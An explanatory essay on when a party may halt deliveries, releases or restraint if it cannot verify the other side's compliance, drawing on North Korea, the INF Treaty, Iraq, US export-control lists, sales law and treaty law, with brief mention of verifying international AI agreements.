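# Suspending deliveries or releases when the other side's compliance cannot be verified

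## What is withheld, and from whom

In November 2002 a tanker carrying 47,000 tons of heavy fuel oil to North Korea received orders to slow down. A consortium run by the United States, South Korea, Japan and the European Union supplied the oil in return for a freeze on North Korea's plutonium programme. Washington had just announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a second, secret programme for enriching uranium. Kerr (2002), in *KEDO Suspends Oil Shipments to North Korea*, reported that exactly what the officials had said was in dispute. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had asked for clarification and received no reply. The consortium let this cargo through and stopped later shipments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies Agree With U.S., Suspend Oil for N. Korea*.

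The suppliers' difficulty arises when two parties each agree to do something, or to refrain from something, in return for what the other does, and one can no longer check the other's conduct. That party must then carry on or stop without knowing whether the other is complying. The problem arises in arms control, sanctions and export controls, food aid, and proposals for companies or states to slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) together.

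The counterparty is the side whose compliance is in question. A delivery is something a party hands to the counterparty, such as fuel, food, computer chips, data, or access to an AI model. A release makes available something the party has been holding back, such as frozen funds or relief from sanctions. Restraint means not doing something one could do, such as testing a weapon. A suspension, or halt, is a temporary stop in meeting one's own obligations, with the option to resume. Termination ends the obligations for good. The consortium KEDO suspended work on two nuclear reactors it had promised North Korea when it announced a one-year stop, with a decision on the project's future to follow (KEDO 2003). Cancelling the reactors would have been a termination, even though work would have stopped in either case.

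The counterparty is not always the one who goes without. A government may break its promises about food aid while households eat the food.

### Deliveries, releases and restraint

Suspending deliveries affects only what has not yet arrived. The tanker held roughly a tenth of the 500,000 tons of oil North Korea was due each year. Once that oil was ashore, the suppliers could withhold the next shipment but had no control over what they had already delivered.

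With a release, the party suspending it already controls what is to be released. It can keep frozen funds frozen without taking any new action, which leaves the counterparty where it was before. If sanctions relief has already begun, stopping it means reimposing restrictions, which takes more work and is more visible. In either case, as with fuel, the halt denies the counterparty a benefit.

A state can also withhold its own restraint. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and together they destroyed 2,692. The White House (2019) announced that the United States would suspend its obligations because Russia had fielded a forbidden missile, a charge Russia denied. The announcement also committed the United States to developing its own ground-launched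 intermediate-range missile.

Russia lost its assurance that day that it would not face American missiles of this type, because the United States was now free to start building them. No shipment to Russia stopped. The word "suspend" can therefore describe opposite acts. A supplier that suspends fuel does less than before, while a state that suspends its restraint does more of the activity that the arrangement existed to limit.

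The second kind of act may suit the other side. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019) quotes Stephen Rademaker, a former American official, who warned in 2014 that Russia might welcome an American decision to end the treaty, and that Washington should avoid a reaction Moscow would see as a reward. A country that wants to be rid of a limit loses little when the other side drops it, but a country short of energy would probably not welcome losing deliveries of fuel oil.

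In AI, a developer may also hold back its own finished model until it is satisfied about safety or about what its rivals are doing. This is a withheld release under the definitions above, but the developer itself loses sales, and customers may go to a rival that has not waited. How much the rival gains depends on where its progress comes from. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. The follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead alone would suggest. Pausing still shrinks the lead, because the follower's own research continues.

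The words "pause" and "suspend" are easy to confuse when the agreement is about AI. A developer that pauses training is accepting a restraint. If two developers had agreed to pause and one of them suspended its side of the agreement, it would be training again.

### Checking, and the time it takes

Verification is the agreed process by which parties gather and assess information to judge whether a state is keeping its obligations. *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, divides the process into monitoring, technical analysis of the results, and a judgement about compliance. Instruments help with the first two steps, but the judgement is partly political, and the parties may not reach one. Conduct is unverified when nobody has shown whether the counterparty is complying or cheating.

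Inspectors have limited staff, equipment and time, so they make mistakes. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes the two standard types: raising an alarm when the inspected party acted legally, and failing to raise one when it acted illegally. The first is a false alarm. Here the term also covers a halt or an accusation against a counterparty that was complying.

An inspectorate can choose how often it raises a false alarm. When the IAEA tests a state's accounts of its nuclear material, it generally sets the probability of a false alarm at a small value, such as 1 per cent, to limit the number of discrepancies its staff must investigate. At 1 per cent, a thousand tests where no material had been diverted would still produce about ten false alarms. A higher alarm threshold would reduce that number, but with the same measurements, more real diversions would also go undetected.

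Speed matters as much as accuracy. The response window is the time between the start of a violation and the point after which answering it no longer helps. Paul Nitze, who negotiated for the United States in the 1980s, defined effective verification as detecting any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side its benefit (quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*). SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, drew nearly the same standard from almost forty years of arms control. It also cautioned that arguments about verification are often really about military doctrine, because someone who thinks small advantages are worthless will accept slower and looser checks than someone who thinks they are worth having. Much of that disagreement is over which violations count as "militarily significant".

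For nuclear material, the IAEA has put numbers on part of the window. Its conversion times are estimates of how long a state would need to turn material into the metal parts of a bomb:

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, already metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of the same materials, mixtures and scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
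| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, or thorium | 3–12 months |

The estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out transport and final assembly. Even so, they show why no single inspection schedule works for every material. A monthly visit could come too late for metal but in good time for low-enriched uranium. The window can also shrink over time. In Gan's model, an agreement keeps the most capable AI systems at a fixed level while computing power keeps growing, so the later a party starts cheating in secret, the less time it needs to catch up with them.

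Research on verification often stops at detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to police international AI agreements, acknowledges that it does not specify what response should follow. A party with a tanker already at sea has to decide whether to complete the delivery, and may have to decide before any violation is detected.

### Continue or halt

Inspection games model a closely related problem. Melvin Dresher and Harold Kuhn introduced them in the early 1960s with American and Soviet arms control in mind. An inspector chooses whether to inspect, and the other player chooses whether to violate. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) gives a simple version in which a violator gains 2 if not inspected and loses 1 if inspected, while the inspector loses 1 by inspecting an honest party and 2 by missing a violation. Neither player has a fixed best move. The payoffs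 balance when the inspector inspects two times in three and the other player cheats one time in four, so some cheating remains even when the inspector chooses sensibly.

The supplier must choose whether to continue or halt deliveries when it can no longer check the counterparty's compliance or its checks have been inconclusive. The counterparty is either complying or cheating. The payoffs below are invented, and higher numbers are better.

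| | Counterparty complies | Counterparty cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier continues** | Supplier 3, counterparty 3 (the bargain works) | Supplier −8, counterparty 5 (a missed violation) |
| **Supplier halts** | Supplier −1, counterparty −3 (a false alarm) | Supplier −2, counterparty 0 (a halt with good cause) |

If the counterparty is complying, the supplier does better to continue, and halting by mistake lowers its payoff by 4 points, from 3 to −1. If the counterparty is cheating, the supplier does better to halt, and continuing by mistake lowers its payoff by 6 points. The right choice therefore depends on whether the counterparty is complying, which the supplier cannot see.

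The counterparty does better by complying only if the supplier's decision to halt depends on the counterparty's conduct. In that case, complying brings the counterparty 3 and cheating brings 0. If the supplier will continue whatever happens, cheating brings 5 and complying 3. If the supplier will halt whatever happens, cheating brings 0 and complying −3, so the counterparty again has a reason to cheat.

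Verification supplies that dependence, and it need not be perfect. Suppose the supplier halts if and only if an alarm sounds, and honest conduct sets one off 1 per cent of the time. An honest counterparty can then expect 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × (−3), or 2.94, while a cheat can expect 5 times the chance of escaping detection. When the IAEA decides how many items to sample, it commonly aims for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent, though it can fall short. At 20 per cent a cheat can expect 4, which is more than an honest counterparty can, but at 50 per cent the figure drops to 2.5, which is slightly less.

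If false alarms rise to 20 per cent, the honest party's expected payoff falls to 1.8, and a one-in-two chance of catching cheats is no longer enough to deter cheating. Halting on every suspicion therefore annoys an honest counterparty and also removes part of its reason for being honest.

The table describes a single round, although most arrangements run for years, and it treats cheating as all or nothing. It also fits fuel deliveries better than missile limits. If the supplier is providing restraint, a halt means resuming the limited activity, so in the bottom right-hand cell both sides are doing it. That outcome may be the worst of the four for everyone, whereas the table treats it as only disappointing.

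### Punishment, sanctions and walking away

A suspension is conditional, and performance resumes when the counterparty meets the condition. Punishment can look the same from outside, but it responds to something the counterparty did and can continue regardless of what the counterparty does next. International law makes a similar distinction for countermeasures, which are normally unlawful steps that a state may take in response to another state's wrongful act. A United Nations commentary describes countermeasures as essentially temporary and justified only until they achieve their aim.

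The condition for resuming deliveries has to be one that an innocent party could meet. When KEDO (2002) announced the halt in oil deliveries, it made future shipments depend on North Korea dismantling its uranium programme. That makes sense if the programme exists, but a party without one could not meet the condition, even if it let inspectors in.

Ordinary sanctions, such as refusing to trade with another state or ending voluntary aid to it, do not require a prior agreement. Suspension means stopping something that was promised, so it needs a justification that a merely unfriendly act does not. If the promise was to lift sanctions, reimposing them suspends that relief, even though the practical result is the same as an ordinary sanction.

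Walking away is termination, and a party can begin that process on the same day it suspends its obligations. The Trump administration's *Statement on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) announced that the United States would stop observing the treaty immediately and leave it in six months unless Russia destroyed the missiles in question. The suspension was formally reversible during those six months.

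A party can also have reasons to leave an agreement that are unrelated to cheating. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) argues that states' views of the risks and benefits of AI are likely to change faster than their views in other fields, so they will probably want a plausible way out of any agreement. It adds that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little freedom. A state might leave because it no longer thinks the agreement is worth having, even if perfect verification showed that the other side had kept every promise.

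## Unverified compliance is not the same as a violation

When American officials visit a foreign company to check what became of goods it bought from the United States, they rate the visit favourable if the buyer is using the goods as the export rules require, unfavourable if they find signs of a breach, and unverified if they cannot complete the check. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) reports 676 of these visits connected with Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Officials rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified.

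An unverified rating may be a reason for more or less suspicion, depending on why the check failed.

### Four reasons a check may be missing

The counterparty may refuse access, as Iraq did in the 1990s when it obstructed inspections of presidential palaces. Because refusing is a choice, it can be evidence about the counterparty's conduct. That evidence is weaker the more often honest parties also refuse.

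In other cases the parties never agreed on a method of verification. Between the world wars the great powers discussed limits on armies and air forces, but Britain resisted the inspections that such limits would have needed. The naval treaties of the same period had no inspections either, as Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, but battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them under construction. Without inspections or good spies, an honest party and a cheat look the same from the first day, so the lack of proof is not evidence against either. But a party that blocked a workable method during the negotiations is closer to one that refuses access.

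Verification technology sometimes cannot distinguish compliance from cheating. Interwar aircraft factories could switch quickly from civil to military production, so counting them revealed little about compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar difficulty in verifying a limit on large AI training runs. According to the paper, power consumption is a poor guide to what a data centre's chips are doing, and most of the methods it reviews need years of further research, but physical access, such as inspectors in data centres, can often make up for missing technology. An inconclusive reading that is equally likely from an honest party and a cheat should neither raise nor lower suspicion. The initial level of suspicion may need to be higher, however, because a party that knows no instrument can catch it has more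 reason to cheat.

Finally, checking may lapse for an outside reason, such as an epidemic closing the borders or the inspecting side withdrawing its staff. The Allies supervised German disarmament closely after the First World War but withdrew the supervision during the 1920s, and British officials worried about whether they could still observe German compliance. Germany later rearmed, but the Allies' withdrawal was not evidence that it would. A lapse leaves the inspecting side relying on older evidence. If an honest party has a 1 per cent chance of starting to cheat in any month, the chance that it has started a year after a fully reliable clean inspection is about 11 per cent, even though it has done nothing suspicious.

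### What a refusal is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule gives how much a refused inspection should change suspicion of cheating. Suppose that 10 per cent of counterparties cheat and that cheats refuse inspection 90 per cent of the time. Of 1,000 counterparties, 100 cheat, and 90 of those refuse. The table shows the results if honest parties refuse 30 per cent or 60 per cent of the time.

| | Honest parties refuse 30% of the time | Honest parties refuse 60% of the time |
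|---|---|---|
| Cheats who refuse | 90 | 90 |
| Honest parties who refuse | 270 | 540 |
| Chance that a party that refuses is cheating | 25% | 14% |
| Chance that a party that accepts is cheating | 1.6% | 2.7% |

The same calculation is quicker in odds. Before the refusal, the odds of cheating are 1 to 9. If honest parties refuse 30 per cent of the time, a cheating party is three times as likely to refuse as an honest one, so a refusal raises the odds to 3 to 9, or one chance in four. If honest parties refuse 60 per cent of the time, a cheating party is only one and a half times as likely to refuse, and the odds rise to 1 to 6, or one chance in seven. If honest parties refused as often as cheating ones, a refusal would not change the odds.

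In the first column, three out of four parties that refuse are honest, even though 90 per cent of cheats refuse. Whether a one-in-four chance that a party is cheating justifies a halt depends on how much harm would result from wrongly halting or wrongly continuing.

Repeated refusals are also easy to overcount. An honest party with a permanent reason to keep inspectors out will refuse every time, so a second and third refusal add almost no evidence of cheating beyond the first. Tripling the odds of cheating with each refusal would raise the probability from 10 to 75 per cent after three, but that calculation is correct only if honest parties decide afresh each time.

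All these percentages are invented. In a real dispute, the honest refusal rate is probably the hardest to estimate, because it requires knowing what an innocent party would fear.

### Why an honest party may refuse

Coe and Vaynman argue that the access needed to prove compliance can also expose a state to attack. Inspectors who confirm that a military base holds no forbidden weapons may also learn how to strike the base or how weak its other forces are.

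They set this out in a model where one state may arm in secret and another tries to detect it. In each period the secret effort produces a weapon with probability λ, and if it does not, the other state detects it with probability τ. The first state will keep its promise only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left-hand side is what the state can expect to lose by cheating. S is the joint gain from a deal, which is the most the other state can offer as a reward and then withdraw. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. W is what the state can expect once it has the weapon, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and k is the cost of the attempt. The factor δ discounts the future.

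As an invented example, let δ be close enough to 1 to ignore, λ be 0.1, S be 4 and k be 0.5. If the prize for success, W − V, is 20, the state stays honest as long as the chance of detection is at least 31 per cent. If the prize is 40, the chance must be at least 86 per cent. A more decisive forbidden weapon therefore requires closer monitoring.

Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, which they call the security requirement. Beyond it, the inspecting state would learn so much that it would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the deal. If the inspected state cannot safely allow more than a 60 per cent chance of detection, a deal is possible with the smaller prize but not with the larger one. The model implies that if openness carried no such danger, the two sides could always make a deal, however strong the temptation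 to cheat, because the inspected state could open up until cheating became pointless.

An honest state may refuse the inspections that would clear it. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspection because some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, a shortage it could tolerate only while other countries did not know about it. British ministers also feared that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to protect it from Germany. An observer who took Britain's opposition as a sign of secret rearmament would have been wrong, because Britain was hiding weakness.

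Negotiators can sometimes make inspection safer. In the early 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors under the INF Treaty could visit almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept the proposal either. The two sides later settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing technical details of permitted ones. When honest parties can safely accept a request, a refusal also becomes more informative, as in the move from the second column of the table to the first.

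The historical evidence is stronger for the Western governments, whose internal papers are open, than for the Soviet Union, whose records of internal discussions are harder to obtain. The model also omits the possibility that an honest party may refuse monitoring to avoid a false alarm. It assumes that monitoring can miss cheating but never produces false alarms, although real inspectors do raise them.

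### The Unverified List

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has a separate category for companies it cannot check. The bureau visits buyers to carry out end-use checks, some of them before it approves a licence. If officials cannot complete a check, the bureau may put the company on the Unverified List.

The eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)* gives three examples of grounds for listing a company: the company cannot show what happened to the goods, officials cannot find it or confirm that it exists, or its own government does not cooperate. The obstacle must be outside the US government's control, so a visit that the bureau neglected to make is not grounds for listing.

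A company can be put on the Unverified List without having committed a violation. In *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that it may lack enough information to put such a company on the Entity List, a harsher list for parties it considers a security risk. Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*, a law firm's guide for exporters, gives the example of a receptionist who does not pass on a letter from the American embassy. That company could end up on the Unverified List alongside one that had diverted its goods.

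Exporters can still trade with a company on the Unverified List, but under tighter conditions. They cannot use licence exceptions, which let exporters ship some controlled goods without applying for a licence. For goods that need no licence, they must first get a signed statement from the buyer that declares the end use, promises not to pass the goods to a prohibited user, and agrees to cooperate with checks on any transaction from the past five years. They must also file an electronic record of each export of physical goods. But to trade with a company on the Entity List, exporters need a licence that the government will probably refuse.

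For years the weak point of the checks was delay by foreign governments. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former American official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that China's Ministry of Commerce routinely constrained them and sometimes allowed officials only half a day. On 7 October 2022 the bureau responded with two deadlines, which Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* summarised. If a check was still incomplete 60 days after the request, the company would go on the Unverified List. If the host government was still blocking the check 60 days after that, officials would begin the interagency process for deciding whether to add the company to the Entity List.

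The same day, the bureau put 31 Chinese organisations, including the memory-chip maker YMTC, on the Unverified List. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Announces New End Use Check Policy* pointed out that a company could now face heavier restrictions because of its government's conduct.

China began to allow more checks. In December 2022, ten weeks after the announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed 26 Chinese parties from the list because it had been able to verify them, according to its *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022). It removed another 27 in August 2023 after successful checks, and said the policy had led directly to the scheduling of visits in China. In December 2023 it was still reporting better Chinese cooperation, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes 4 Chinese Companies From Unverified List* (2023).

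The bureau was judging its own policy, but the timing supports its account. The deadlines gave refusal more serious consequences, so a government that had been stalling had a reason to stop. The 53 Chinese parties in those two groups passed once officials could see them, which shows how little a blocked visit had revealed about the individual companies. These parties may not be typical, because Beijing could have arranged visits first to companies it expected to pass, and a company with months of warning has time to put its records in order.

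The same threat failed with Russia. In December 2022 the bureau moved nine Russian parties from the Unverified List to the Entity List because their government had prevented timely checks. The United States was already refusing licences for many kinds of goods bound for Russia, so the Russian government probably had less to gain from allowing the checks.

An incomplete check often had no consequence. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that none of the 29 unverified checks in fiscal 2022, and only 8 of the 65 in fiscal 2023, led to a place on the Unverified List. Listing was optional, but staff told the auditors that they should have nominated the parties in 19 of the other cases. Adding parties to an internal watch list was mandatory, but staff failed to do so in 15 of the 94 cases and took almost two years to add one party. The auditors described the follow-up to both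 unfavourable and unverified checks as a way to "hold violators accountable", although an unverified check has not identified a violator.

The regulation still had the same three examples in August 2026, and Diaz Trade Law's guide described the second 60-day step as still in force. But in June 2026, Reuters reported that Washington had added nobody to the Entity List since the previous October, because officials wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing (*US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, The Straits Times, 2026). Listings were pending for more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks. A foreign government that saw this had less reason to fear the second deadline.

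In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List over a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips, without asserting that any diversion had happened, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Companies can therefore be added to the harsher list on suspicion too. A rule described in Covington's *US Department of Commerce Expands End User Controls* (2025) would make a listing even more serious by extending its restrictions to companies that listed parties own by half or more. The bureau has suspended that rule until 10 January 2027 under its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

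### Iraq, 1991–2003

The United Nations withheld sanctions relief from Iraq. Security Council Resolution 687, adopted in April 1991 after the Gulf War, required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. The ban on Iraqi exports would end once the Council agreed that Iraq had done so, which meant that doubt alone was enough to keep the sanctions in place. Researchers still dispute the sanctions' effects on Iraqi civilians.

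The inspectors never reached that finding. Iraq had destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without inspectors present, so they had to try to match incomplete records to weapons that no longer existed. They were also out of the country from December 1998 to November 2002, and their evidence became outdated.

After the 2003 invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded that Iraq had largely destroyed its stockpiles more than a decade earlier. According to Coe and Vaynman's summary of its findings, Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and had suspended its programmes by 1996, but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Iraq had met the central demand to disarm while breaking its obligation to let inspectors confirm that it had.

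Coe and Vaynman, who draw on research by Gregory Koblentz, think Saddam Hussein's regime obstructed inspections mainly to protect his life. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him at the time. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with his opponents. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had good reason to search them, but a search would reveal how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office, which had the job of concealing weapons programmes, also ran his personal security.

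Captured recordings support this explanation. In them, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites linked to his security. After the war, some investigators thought instead that he had wanted Iran or his enemies at home to believe he still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject that view, although he could have had both motives.

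Many American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Some intelligence analysts pointed out that concern for the regime's security could also explain it. If so, in the table's terms, an honest Iraq would have refused often too.

Suspicion was still reasonable on other grounds. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War. For years afterwards it hid parts of that programme and most of its biological weapons work, and outsiders learned of this only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. Iraq also kept the experts it would need to start again. Someone who knew this might have put the chance of continued cheating at 80 per cent before counting any refusal. Even if a cheating state was only one and a half times as likely to refuse as a compliant one, a refusal would have raised that figure to 86 per cent.

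Iraq's skill at concealment also made searches that found nothing less reassuring. If the chance of cheating was 80 per cent and a cheating Iraq could escape detection 80 per cent of the time, a search that found nothing would lower that chance only to 76 per cent. American intelligence agencies judged in 1997, 1999 and 2002 that the programmes continued, and Coe and Vaynman say these judgements rested almost entirely on presumption. That presumption was a fair reason to ask for more inspections before lifting sanctions, but it did not amount to finding weapons.

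Scholars dispute whether any inspections could have settled the matter. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, two political scientists, argue that inspectors could not have proved that Iraq had no hidden programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that permanent, unrestricted access would have satisfied the United States, noting that the Iraq Survey Group carried out a search on that scale at modest cost. The group worked after the invasion had removed Saddam from power, so its work shows that inspectors could search the country thoroughly, but not that he could have allowed such a search while the United States was trying to overthrow him.

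## The legal right to stop performing on suspicion

The Security Council could withhold sanctions relief from Iraq on doubt alone, but most arrangements do not require the other side to prove its compliance. A party that has promised to deliver fuel or limit its missiles needs a legal reason to stop. Reasonable doubt can be enough under a sales contract, but a state bound by a treaty usually has to show that the other side broke its promise.

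### Doubt in sales contracts

In the United States, a buyer or seller who doubts that the other side will perform can turn to section 2-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states adopt with local changes. According to the New York State Senate's *Right to Adequate Assurance of Performance*, each party must avoid impairing the other's expectation that it will perform. A party that loses confidence in the other can therefore act before the other misses a delivery or payment.

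Suppose a utility has ordered pumps in monthly batches and pays for each batch in advance. In early March it learns that workers at the pump factory are on strike. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The utility needs reasonable grounds for insecurity about the manufacturer's performance. The strike would probably qualify.
2. It writes to the manufacturer and demands adequate assurance that the pumps will come.
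3. While it waits, it may hold back the payment for April's batch, if that is commercially reasonable. It must still pay anything it owes for pumps it already has.
4. The manufacturer has a reasonable time to answer, and never more than 30 days. If the demand arrives on 2 March, the last possible date is 1 April.
5. If the manufacturer gives adequate assurance, the utility must resume payment. If it does not, it has repudiated the contract: the law treats it as having refused to perform, and the utility can buy elsewhere and claim damages.

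Feed & Grain's *Avoiding a Bumper Harvest Train Wreck*, an article for grain traders, cites American decisions that circumstances outside the contract may be sufficient grounds for demanding assurance of performance. It adds that the demand must be clear. The *Sales and Leases Outline*, a study guide, lists failure to answer questions about performance among the possible grounds. A counterparty that makes its compliance impossible to check may therefore give the other side a reason to demand assurance.

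The assurance can take forms other than an inspection. *Adequate Assurance of Performance under the UN Convention on Contracts* (Kryla-Cudna, 2021) lists proof that a strike is over, proof of a new source of raw materials, and an irrevocable letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay. In one American case, a written promise was enough because the two companies had done business for about five years. A company known for cutting corners would have to offer more. This flexibility lets an honest company with secrets to protect offer a guarantee instead of opening its factory.

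The main objection to the rule is that it can make a party do more than it promised. A buyer that agreed to pay after delivery may have to provide a bank guarantee at its own expense. The requirement of reasonable grounds limits this, but a supplier that wants better terms still has an incentive to find reasons to doubt that the buyer will pay.

The United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG) usually governs sales between companies in different countries. Under Article 71, a party may suspend performance if it becomes apparent that the other side will not perform a substantial part of its obligations. The cause must be a serious weakness in the other side's finances or ability to perform, or its conduct in preparing or carrying out the contract. Kryla-Cudna describes the required likelihood of non-performance as high or substantial, as judged by a reasonable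 person. A seller whose goods are already on their way can stop the carrier from handing them over.

The suspending party must give notice immediately, and must resume if the other side provides adequate assurance. UNCITRAL (2016), the UN's trade law commission, reports that courts have uniformly refused to let a party rely on the right to suspend without that notice. A German court awarded a buyer damages because the seller had halted delivery without telling it promptly. Courts have also rejected weak grounds for suspension. One buyer could not suspend when less than 2 per cent of its order (420 of 22,400 kilograms) was defective. Courts have disagreed about late payment. A Belgian court accepted a seven-month delay as grounds for suspension, while a Chinese court held that mere delay in earlier payments was not enough.

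A party that stops performing because of the other side's poor credit must also prove that the credit worsened after they signed. By the same reasoning, a party that signed knowing it could not verify the other side's compliance would have difficulty using that uncertainty to justify stopping.

The two laws differ most in what happens when the other side gives no assurance. Under the American code, a party that fails to give assurance within the time limit has repudiated the contract. Article 71 sets no time limit and no consequence for failing to give assurance. Canada and Australia tried to change this at the 1980 conference that adopted the convention. The Canadian delegate described a buyer who hears that a manufacturer may be unable to build the equipment for a hydroelectric plant. The buyer can only suspend payment while the whole project falls further behind. The other delegates rejected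 the proposal because they wanted to allow a party to end a contract only for the most serious breaches.

Some scholars argue that silence after a request for assurance should be enough to end the contract. Kryla-Cudna disagrees, arguing that the convention gives the suspected party an opportunity to provide assurance, not a duty, and that the party may stay silent because it thinks the suspicion is baseless. On this view, a court should weigh silence with the other evidence, much as one would weigh a refused inspection using Bayes' rule. The American approach settles the matter sooner, but an honest party that cannot give adequate assurance may lose the contract.

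### Treaties and material breach

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) has no procedure for demanding assurance that the other side will comply. Under Article 60, a party to a treaty between two states may suspend or terminate it if the other commits a material breach. A material breach is a rejection of the treaty without legal justification, or a violation of a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the ...". Neither a minor violation nor a well-founded fear of a serious one is enough.

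If a state breaches a treaty with more than two parties, the innocent parties can suspend the treaty together if they all agree. A party that the breach especially affects may suspend it towards the offender alone. Any innocent party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. A breach of an arms limit could meet this last test, since one state's secret weapons can make restraint dangerous for all the others.

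Article 60 does not permit a state to suspend the provisions of humanitarian treaties that protect people. For example, a state may not mistreat prisoners of war even if its enemy has done so.

Under Article 65, even a state with good grounds to stop performing must notify the other parties of what it intends to do and why, then normally wait at least three months. If nobody objects, it can go ahead. If another party objects, they must look for a peaceful solution, and if they haven't found one after 12 months, either side can ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation. Three months is far longer than a prepared state would need to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts. The Convention allows a shorter wait in cases of "special urgency" but does not define the term.

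Suspension releases the parties from performing the suspended obligations, but under Article 72 they must not do anything while it lasts that would tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption.

Article 57 allows suspension whenever a treaty provides for it or all the parties consent, so negotiators could write a clause that permits a halt on reasonable doubt. They could also choose a process that begins with a complaint, like the snapback of UN sanctions in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Without such a clause, a state that only suspects a violation must keep performing or find another legal basis for stopping.

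### Countermeasures

A state can also leave the treaty in force and withhold performance as a countermeasure. Withholding performance would be unlawful if the other side had done nothing wrong. Chatham House, a British policy institute, notes that this right is generally considered part of customary international law, which binds states even without a treaty.

The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions under which a state may stop performing its obligations in response to another state's breach. The other state must have committed an internationally wrongful act, and the injured state may direct its response only at that state. It must first demand that the other state comply and offer to negotiate, although it may take urgent steps to protect its rights, such as freezing assets that could quickly leave the country. It should choose reversible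 measures and must end them when the other state has complied and made good the injury.

The response must also be proportionate. The *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) require it to be "commensurate with the injury suffered". The injured state does not have to withhold the same kind of performance. It could, for example, freeze funds in response to a broken trade agreement. But the International Law Commission, which drafted the articles, considers a measure more likely to be proportionate if it concerns the same obligation or a closely related one. States may not suspend certain duties as a countermeasure, including the ban on using force, the protection of fundamental human rights, and humanitarian rules against reprisals.

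Suspicion of a breach is not a defence. A state that takes countermeasures on its own assessment of the facts "acts at its peril", the Commission warns, and may have to answer for its own wrongful conduct if it was mistaken. In a 1978 arbitration between the United States and France over air services, the tribunal remarked that each state judges its own legal position. The Commission rejected the reading that an unjustified belief in a breach is therefore enough. The tribunal went on to find that France had broken the agreement, and did not decide that an unjustified American belief would have been sufficient.

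The legal effect of a false alarm therefore varies:

| Rule | What the halting party needs | When it may stop | If its suspicion was mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Commercial Code, section 2-609 | Reasonable grounds for insecurity | After a written demand for assurance | The halt was lawful if the grounds were reasonable |
| UN sales convention, Article 71 | Apparent future failure to perform a substantial part | At once, with immediate notice | The halt was lawful if a reasonable person would have expected the failure |
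| Vienna Convention, Article 60 | A material breach | Normally three months after notice, if nobody objects | The state had no right to suspend |
| Countermeasures | A wrongful act by the other state | After a demand and an offer to negotiate, unless urgent | The state has itself broken international law |

A commercial supplier can suspend deliveries on an honest suspicion that proves wrong without breaking its contract, but a government that stops performing a treaty obligation on the same evidence takes a legal risk. Often, though, no court can rule on the dispute.

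### Greece and the Interim Accord

One such dispute did reach the International Court of Justice. In 1995 Greece and the country now called North Macedonia signed an Interim Accord while they continued to argue over that country's name. Greece promised not to object to North Macedonia joining international organisations as long as it was referred to there as "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". In 2008 Greece nevertheless objected to North Macedonia joining NATO, and North Macedonia sued.

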